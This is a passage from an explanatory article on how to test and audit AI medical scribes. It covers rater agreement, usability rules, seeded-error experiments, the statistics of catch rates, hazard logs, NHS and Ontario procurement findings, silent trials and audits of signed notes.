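Agreement between raters has varied in later studies. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, pairs of raters gave identical scores 62% of the time, but their average agreement after correction for chance was only 0.19. The two figures can differ this much because raters who nearly always give high marks will often match by chance. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* found much better agreement, 0.74, with a version of the instrument adapted for incident reports. Studies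 that use the instrument should therefore report how well their own raters agreed.

### Eleven scribes and human note-takers

The largest gap between AI and human notes on this instrument comes from a Veterans Health Administration study, published in Annals of Internal Medicine in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who wrote them, using a ten-item version of the instrument with a maximum score of 50.

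Actors played the patients. The cases were low back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a pharmacist's consultation and a nurse's follow-up for heart failure. Federal Practitioner reports that two recordings had speakers with non-English accents, one had background noise and one had a speaker in a medical mask.

The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The gap was widest for back pain (43.8 compared with 20.3), which was the recording with background noise, according to epocrates. Across the cases, the AI notes trailed most on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, by 1.0 to 1.2 points out of 5 (HealthDay, 2026).

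Disagreement between raters is unlikely to explain a 23.5-point gap in a blinded test, because random differences would tend to obscure the gap rather than consistently favour the humans. But raters may have recognised the AI's style and marked it down. The published averages also pool all 11 products, and the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting results for individual vendors, so a hospital can't tell from the averages whether its own AI scribe did well.

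Other evaluations have found the opposite, including the comparison of 18 pairs of notes in which AI notes scored slightly higher than clinicians'. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* cites an evaluation in which AI notes scored 48 out of 50. Differences in recordings, products and raters could all contribute to the differing results. The veterans' study is a good reason to test scribes with noise and masks, but it is weak evidence that humans generally write better notes than AI.

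The test also compared unedited AI drafts with finished human notes. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow quoted by Federal Practitioner, points out that the edited note is the one that enters the chart. This comparison favored the human note-takers, but they also worked from recordings instead of seeing a patient.

### User testing in US certification

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the US standards for certified electronic health record (EHR) software, which hospitals and doctors need to avoid certain cuts in Medicare payments. ONC's "safety-enhanced design" criterion required developers to run summative usability tests with users and report the results.

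In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping this requirement. Its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the entire criterion would be removed. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency argued that developers had widely adopted the underlying practices, that few people used the published information, and that the administrative cost was no longer justified.

Raj Ratwani, a human-factors researcher and co-author of the experiment with faulty replies, told KFF Health News that weaker rules could make records confusing and lead to errors. He described a medication list with 30 versions of Tylenol, from which a doctor could easily pick the wrong one. Ryan Howells, a consultant to digital health companies, supported the proposal and said the old rules burdened developers far too much.

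Reports that nobody reads do little for safety, but widespread testing under a legal requirement does not show that companies would keep testing without one. The direct loss for AI drafts is probably small. Ratwani says there was already no federal safeguard for vetting scribe software, so the change mainly affects the record systems in which the drafts appear.

ONC published a final rule on 28 October 2026 that takes effect on 28 December and removes 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, safety-enhanced design remains, but developers will only have to attest that they meet it. The rule drops the summative testing and reporting requirements, as well as requirements for developers to tell users how predictive AI tools were built and tested.

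Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that more will depend on contracts between developers and healthcare providers. A hospital could make evidence from user tests a condition of purchase, and specify that the participants include clinicians like its own and that the tasks include checking AI drafts.

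## Testing safety

A safety test has to measure how many harmful errors remain in the record after clinicians finish their reviews. Clinicians can miss these errors even when a usability test shows that they review quickly and without frustration.

### Errors left after review

The earlier formula for errors left after review applies here too, counting only harmful errors: harmful errors in drafts × (1 − catch rate).

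Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts each contain one harmful error. If clinicians catch 30% of the errors, 70 reach the record. An interface that raises the catch rate to 60% cuts this to 40. A model that made half as many errors would cut it to 35 at the old catch rate, so improving the interface can keep nearly as many errors out of the record as halving the model's errors.

The catch rate in this formula has to be the rate for harmful errors. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors are harmful, and clinicians catch 56 of the 80 trivial errors but only 4 of the harmful ones. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but clinicians miss 16 of the 20 harmful errors.

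Hospitals also need to know how many errors their notes contained before they adopted AI. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* used the same severity scale to rate errors in AI-written and handwritten notes from 49 consultations. Moderate and severe errors were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes, even though no clinician had reviewed the AI's. The paper focuses on low- and middle-income countries, and the gap may be smaller where doctors type full notes into an electronic record.

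### A seeded-error experiment

A *seeded error* is a known error that researchers place in a draft to test whether reviewers catch it. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether showing the source passage beside every dose, allergy and examination finding helps clinicians more than an ordinary editing screen. The experiment could run as follows:

1. The researchers collect recorded consultations and AI drafts, and two clinicians correct each draft against the audio. If they skipped this step, the drafts would contain errors that nobody had counted.
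2. They plant one error in some of the drafts, copying mistakes that real scribes make, such as a halved dose, a missing allergy or a physical examination during a telephone call. The set covers every class of error and several levels of severity.
3. They leave the other drafts clean, to see whether a screen leads people to "correct" things that were right.
4. They randomly assign each clinician to use one screen first and the other second, with different consultations on each. Across the whole group, every faulty draft appears equally often on both screens.
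5. Clinicians watch the consultation before reviewing its note, since in practice they would remember some of it. They then work under a realistic time limit, without knowing how many drafts contain errors.
6. Assessors who don't know which screen a clinician used compare the final text with the clean draft. An error counts as caught only if the final text is right.

For the second step, researchers can borrow a severity scale from audits of drafts. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five digital scribes. They classed each error in the notes as an omission, a commission or a partly correct statement, then rated its potential for harm on a scale from a US government health agency. The study measured errors in drafts, so it provides the first half of the formula but not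 the catch rate.

The results should include false corrections and review time as well as the catch rate. Here are some invented results for 1,000 drafts, 100 of them with one seeded error:

| Measure | Ordinary screen | Screen with source passages |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 30% | 60% |
| Seeded errors remaining | 70 | 40 |
| New errors from false corrections | 10 | 30 |
| Total errors remaining | 80 | 70 |
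| Average review time | 60 seconds | 95 seconds |

The new screen doubles the catch rate but removes only ten errors overall, and the reviews take almost ten more hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the caught errors are compared with the false corrections, so the researchers should grade the false corrections for severity too.

An experiment can be fairly small if the effect is large. Researchers need about 42 independent reviews of faulty drafts on each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 30% to 40%, they need about 356. To test omissions, wrong doses and invented findings separately, they would need a full sample for each.

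### Why seeded errors can overstate vigilance

If half the drafts in an experiment are faulty, participants soon notice and start looking for mistakes. In a clinic, the same people might read dozens of accurate notes before reaching one with a serious error, and their attention would probably drift. People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It is best known from visual searches, such as checking baggage for weapons.

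Making errors rarer in the experiment takes more of clinicians' time. To get 100 reviews of faulty drafts, researchers need 200 reviews in total if half the drafts have an error, but 2,000 if one in 20 does. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 67 hours instead of about seven.

A cheaper option is to give some participants a session with frequent errors and others a session with rare ones, and measure how far the catch rate falls when errors are rare. Researchers could also keep errors rare and recruit more clinicians for shorter sessions, but a short session may end before participants get bored.

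Participants also know they are being studied. In the simulation with faulty replies to patients, four of the 18 drafts contained errors, probably a higher rate of serious errors than most clinicians see. Physicians still missed about two thirds of them. If the test made physicians more alert than usual, they miss an even larger share in ordinary work.

Planting errors in real drafts would avoid some of these problems, but the software would have to reveal and remove each error before the note reached the record. If that step failed, the test could harm a patient.

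### What no misses in 100 trials can establish

Suppose clinicians review 100 drafts with seeded errors and catch every one. The true miss rate could still be about 3%. If *p* is the true miss rate and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)^100. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

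If a test produces no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but researchers usually ask each clinician to review several drafts. A careful doctor who catches one error will probably catch the next, so ten reviews by the same doctor contain less information than one review each by ten doctors. A common adjustment is:

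effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number per clinician, and *ρ* measures how alike one clinician's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different clinicians) to 1 (identical). If ten clinicians each review ten faulty drafts and *ρ* is 0.2, the 100 trials count as about 36 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 3% to about 8%. If *ρ* is 1, they count as only ten, and the limit is 26%. Researchers can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no misses, because all the results are the same, so they have to estimate it from other studies.

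Reusing drafts causes a similar problem. If 100 doctors all catch the same misspelled drug name, researchers learn a lot about how doctors handle that misspelling but almost nothing about how they handle other errors.

### Hazard logs and safety cases

An experiment tests only the failures that its designers thought of. *Hazard analysis* is a structured way of looking for others before anyone uses the product. Clinicians, engineers and safety staff go through each step of the work and ask how it could contribute to harming a patient. They record each hazard in a *hazard log*, with its causes, the measures that control it and the risk that remains. An entry for a scribe might look like this:

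| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The signed note gives the wrong dose |
| Possible causes | Misheard speech; an out-of-date medication list |
| Possible harm | A colleague prescribes from the note and the patient gets too much or too little |
| Controls | Source passage beside each dose; clinician confirms each dose |
| Evidence that the controls work | Catch rate for seeded dose errors; audits of signed notes |
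| Remaining risk | Likelihood and severity, with a named person who accepts them |

The evidence row matters most for an interface. Nearly every entry could list "the clinician reviews the note" as a control, but nobody knows how much that review reduces the risk without measuring what share of errors clinicians catch.

A *safety case* is an argument, based on the log and other evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. England has two standards for this work: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer, manage clinical risks and keep safety documents throughout development. Hospitals and general practices must assess the risks again for their own setting, because a scribe that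 is safe in a quiet consulting room may not be safe in an emergency department.

NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, describes compliance as legally required. The review describes the duty on health and care bodies more precisely. They currently have to "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than having to comply with them. The review says future versions are expected to use stronger powers that Parliament has since passed.

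The current versions of the standards date from 2018, before hospitals used language models to write notes. In 11 focus groups held in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers said that AI governance was missing, asked for stronger monitoring after products go live, and said that existing ways of enforcing compliance were not enough. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes during 2026 and 2027, so some hospitals have had to write theirs without official examples.

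The physicians Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) say in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that many digital tools in the health service lack basic safety assurance despite existing standards. They want hospitals to insist on the safety documents before signing a contract. Atiku adds that even a completed safety case does not specify what help a clinician needs during a particular visit to notice an invented finding or an omission. A seeded-error experiment could provide some of that information if the hospital included the results in its safety case.

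### What NHS England asks adopters to obtain and audit

NHS England tells hospitals to ask for a supplier's evidence and then collect their own. Its guidance and the July 2026 letter to hospital leaders cover these steps:

| When | What the hospital should obtain or do |
|---|---|
| Before buying | The supplier's DCB0129 safety case report |
| | Evidence of accuracy, including rates of errors and omissions found by clinicians or other intended users |
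| | The supplier's process for detecting and managing serious incidents |
| | Contract rights to check performance and audit compliance, including when the AI model changes |
| Before use | Its own DCB0160 safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan, overseen by a clinical safety officer |
| During use | Continuing audits of clinical notes, with reviews of incident reports and system performance |
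| | Monitoring data that it collects and analyses independently of the manufacturer |
| | Checks on how well the scribe works for people with different accents |

Independent monitoring matters because suppliers and hospitals can count different things as errors, and a supplier may have measured its error rate on easier consultations. The guidance suggests comparing the supplier's reported figures with those the hospital observes. For a fair comparison, the hospital would have to apply the supplier's definition of an error to its own notes.

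Hospitals must follow these steps even for a pilot, which may last up to four months, and the supplier must still comply. NHS England's register of scribe suppliers is not proof of safety, because the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

The error rates in this list describe the product. A hospital would also need to ask how many errors clinicians caught on the supplier's screen, how the supplier tested this, and whether the drafts used in the test came from the version the hospital is buying.

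### Ontario's test of 20 approved scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes what happened when a public buyer did test products before approving them. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent the same two simulated recordings to every supplier that reached the second stage of its selection. Medical professionals then judged whether each scribe's notes were accurate and complete. The auditors read the evaluators' comments on the 20 scribes that won approval:

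| Problem in the notes | Scribes, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody mentioned | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental health details missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Mental health details missing in both tests | 6 |

Some of the invented details were potentially dangerous. One kind of note included "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses.

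All 20 AI scribes had at least one problem and still won approval, because accuracy counted for only 20 of 530 points. A supplier could earn up to 159 points for its presence in Ontario. The pass mark was 371 points overall, with no minimum for accuracy, so a scribe could score zero on accuracy and still qualify.

These results are good evidence that the selection process was weak, but they don't reliably measure how often the scribes make mistakes. Although 12 of 20 products recorded a wrong drug, this does not mean that 60% of notes contain one. Each product wrote only two notes, and by the same calculation as before, a scribe that recorded the right drugs in two independent tests could still get them wrong in up to 78% of similar visits. The counts also depend on what the evaluators chose to write down. The auditors finished their fieldwork in November 2025, so newer versions may do better.

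The test may also have made some products look better than they were. Suppliers produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. But the auditors note that a supplier could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. They recommend live demonstrations, which Supply Ontario says it will consider. It rejected their advice to give more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

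Nobody reviewed these drafts as a treating doctor would, so the test did not measure how many errors doctors would catch. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors arose during testing and that doctors make the final treatment decisions (CP24, 2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research group, considers the errors a manageable risk if buyers exercise discipline and people review the notes. Both positions depend on doctors catching most of the errors.

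The auditors want AI scribes to make doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed to explore this for future purchases, but a confirmation, like a signature, would not show how carefully the doctor had checked the note. Auditor general Shelley Spence's voice sounded unusual when her own doctor used a scribe, so she asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards, Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports.

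### Sandboxes, silent trials and staged release

Before software reaches patients, a hospital can try it in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the working environment where mistakes cannot enter the live record. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (2026) describes one that Gleason, Kidu and colleagues built at Johns Hopkins University for patient messages. They ran GPT-4.1 on 6,941 past messages from 497 accounts of older adults. The model classified each message by author and topic, flagged urgent ones and drafted replies. Staff could compare the results of different prompts side by side.

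Sandbox testing revealed problems that a team could fix before release. When a patient mentioned a husband or wife, the model sometimes mistook the message for one written by a relative. Some draft replies were long and generic and did not address the patient's concern. Clinicians also wanted more of the patient's history because they found it hard to judge a draft without it.

The team did not measure accuracy, and the sandbox differed from a clinic in ways that could affect the drafts. To protect privacy, software removed names and other identifying details, and sometimes drug names too, so a draft might be vague because the drug's name was missing from the model's input. A sandbox also cannot show how staff behave when a patient is waiting for the answer.

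In a *silent trial*, the software runs during real patients' normal care, but the people treating them do not see its output. An AI scribe could draft a note while the doctor writes one, and researchers could check both against the recording. This would show how well the scribe handles real accents, interruptions and background noise, and would provide the comparison with human notes that simulations often lack. For decision support, researchers can compare the hidden advice with the patient's later diagnosis, knowing that it did not influence the doctor. They need a rule for when to tell the doctor what the software found, because it may identify an emergency that the doctor has missed.

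A silent trial can estimate how often drafts contain errors, but not how often clinicians catch them, because clinicians don't review the drafts. To measure both in practice, a hospital needs a *staged release*. A few clinicians start using the software, the hospital checks their signed notes, and more clinicians join only if the results are good enough. The hospital should decide in advance which results would make it stop. If it chooses at random which clinics start first, it can also compare them with clinics still waiting.

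Even a long pilot can miss uncommon errors. Ten clinicians who each see 20 patients a day would produce about 16,000 notes in four months. If the hospital checks 300 at random and finds no harmful errors, 1% of all the notes, or about 160, could still contain one.

Each new version of the model needs its own smaller release. In HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026), Abridge says it tests new versions of its scribe directly against earlier ones. Hospitals could do something similar by running a saved set of recorded consultations through every update. This would catch a sudden rise in drug errors without taking much of clinicians' time, but hospitals would need to add new recordings occasionally so that suppliers could not tune the software to the old ones.

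### Auditing signed notes

Once a scribe is in use, an audit of signed notes is the most direct way to measure the errors that remain. The auditor needs the recording, the original draft and the signed note for each visit. Suppose a hospital checks 400 randomly chosen visits. The drafts contain 60 errors, and 24 of them are still in the signed notes. Clinicians caught 60% of the draft errors, and about six per 100 notes reached the record, plus any errors the clinicians introduced themselves.

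The audit depends on the recordings, so the hospital has to choose its sample before the software deletes them. NHS England's guidance suggests asking suppliers how long they keep recordings, transcripts and final outputs for monitoring and audit.

Ekstrom recommends auditing each stage of the scribe software separately. The audit first measures the share of words the software gets wrong for speakers of each language, accent and dialect, then checks whether it attributes remarks to the right person, and finally identifies which clinical facts it leaves out. An average error rate can look acceptable even when patients with one accent get much worse notes. If the problem begins in speech recognition, changing how the scribe summarises will not fix it.

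Auditors miss errors too, and a second auditor can help estimate how many. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. If they search independently, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about 5 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both are likely to miss the same subtle omissions.

Random sampling finds few examples of rare, serious errors. To find more, a hospital can check extra notes that involve new drugs, allergies or telephone examinations, but it should report the results separately, or its overall error rate will look worse than it is.

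### Incident reports and patients' stories

Incident reports can reveal failures that no audit was designed to find. They cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because they include only errors that someone noticed and reported. A rise in reports could mean that the software has become worse or that staff have become better at reporting.

Fortune (2025) describes a British patient whose record contained an AI tool's false diagnosis. A clinician was supposed to review the tool's output, but the practice apparently did not correct the errors before they entered the record. Even one such case shows that clinician review can fail, and investigators can ask why, for example whether the reviewer saw the source or had too little time.

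Patients are another source of reports. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories people chose to submit. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. A patient with a communication disability said the AI-written notes did not match what they had meant to say. In another story, a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones.

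The stories show that patients sometimes notice errors that clinicians have missed, and that staff may need to check more carefully when a patient has difficulty communicating. The stories do not show how often this happens, because people with a bad experience may be more likely to write in. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians in their own notes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports another case collected by the group, in which a scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one. With 27 scribes in use in England, a hospital would also need to know which product made the mistake.

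The poll is representative of the public, but it measures only opinions and awareness. Of the 2,795 people who had attended an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of their clinicians may not have used one. Patients who don't know that software wrote their notes are unlikely to report a mistake as an AI error, so telling them could improve monitoring as well as trust.

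Who has to follow up a report depends partly on whether the scribe is a medical device. Device manufacturers must monitor their products after release and report serious incidents to the MHRA. For scribes that the MHRA does not count as devices, hospitals have to do more of the monitoring and follow-up through their own incident systems. Two months before the MHRA adopted its new position, the Ontario auditors had praised England for directing hospitals to use scribes registered as devices.

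### What published evaluations measure

Most published studies of AI scribes do not measure the errors left after review. Yesil (2026) argued in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* that health systems track user satisfaction while neglecting safety. The evidence is a scoping review in The Lancet Digital Health of 52 studies published between 2023 and 2026, only four of which were randomised controlled trials. Clinicians were consistently satisfied, but few studies formally audited accuracy, and hardly any studies in real clinics graded the potential harm of errors. Those that audited notes found substantial error rates, and omissions were a recurring problem.

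The review proposes a two-part checklist called REDI-ADS. Before release, developers would test the software and define the kinds of error they count. Hospitals would then have to show that the software fits safely into clinical work and keep monitoring it.

Other reviews describe similar gaps. Ekstrom examined six evaluations from real clinics. Five used established methods to measure efficiency and five used them to measure satisfaction, but none systematically compared AI-written notes with human ones. In *Validating Digital Scribes*, Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers test these products. Their main conclusion is the title of a summary of their work, *Digital scribe validation remains at an early stage*. A University of Edinburgh review of 27 papers found that the evidence on risks was thin compared with the speed of adoption, according to Medical Economics'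 *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026).

These reviews cover published research, which may differ from what hospitals measure. Ekstrom notes that some organisations may have done internal tests without releasing the results. But other hospitals cannot learn from unpublished tests, and buyers cannot judge their quality.

Even a randomised trial may not show whether a scribe makes the record safer. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, Cheng (2026) reports that measures of burnout improved somewhat in the Los Angeles trial of two scribes, but both products made clinically significant errors. To measure the effect on safety, a trial would have to record visits in the control group too, and check the signed notes from both groups against the audio.
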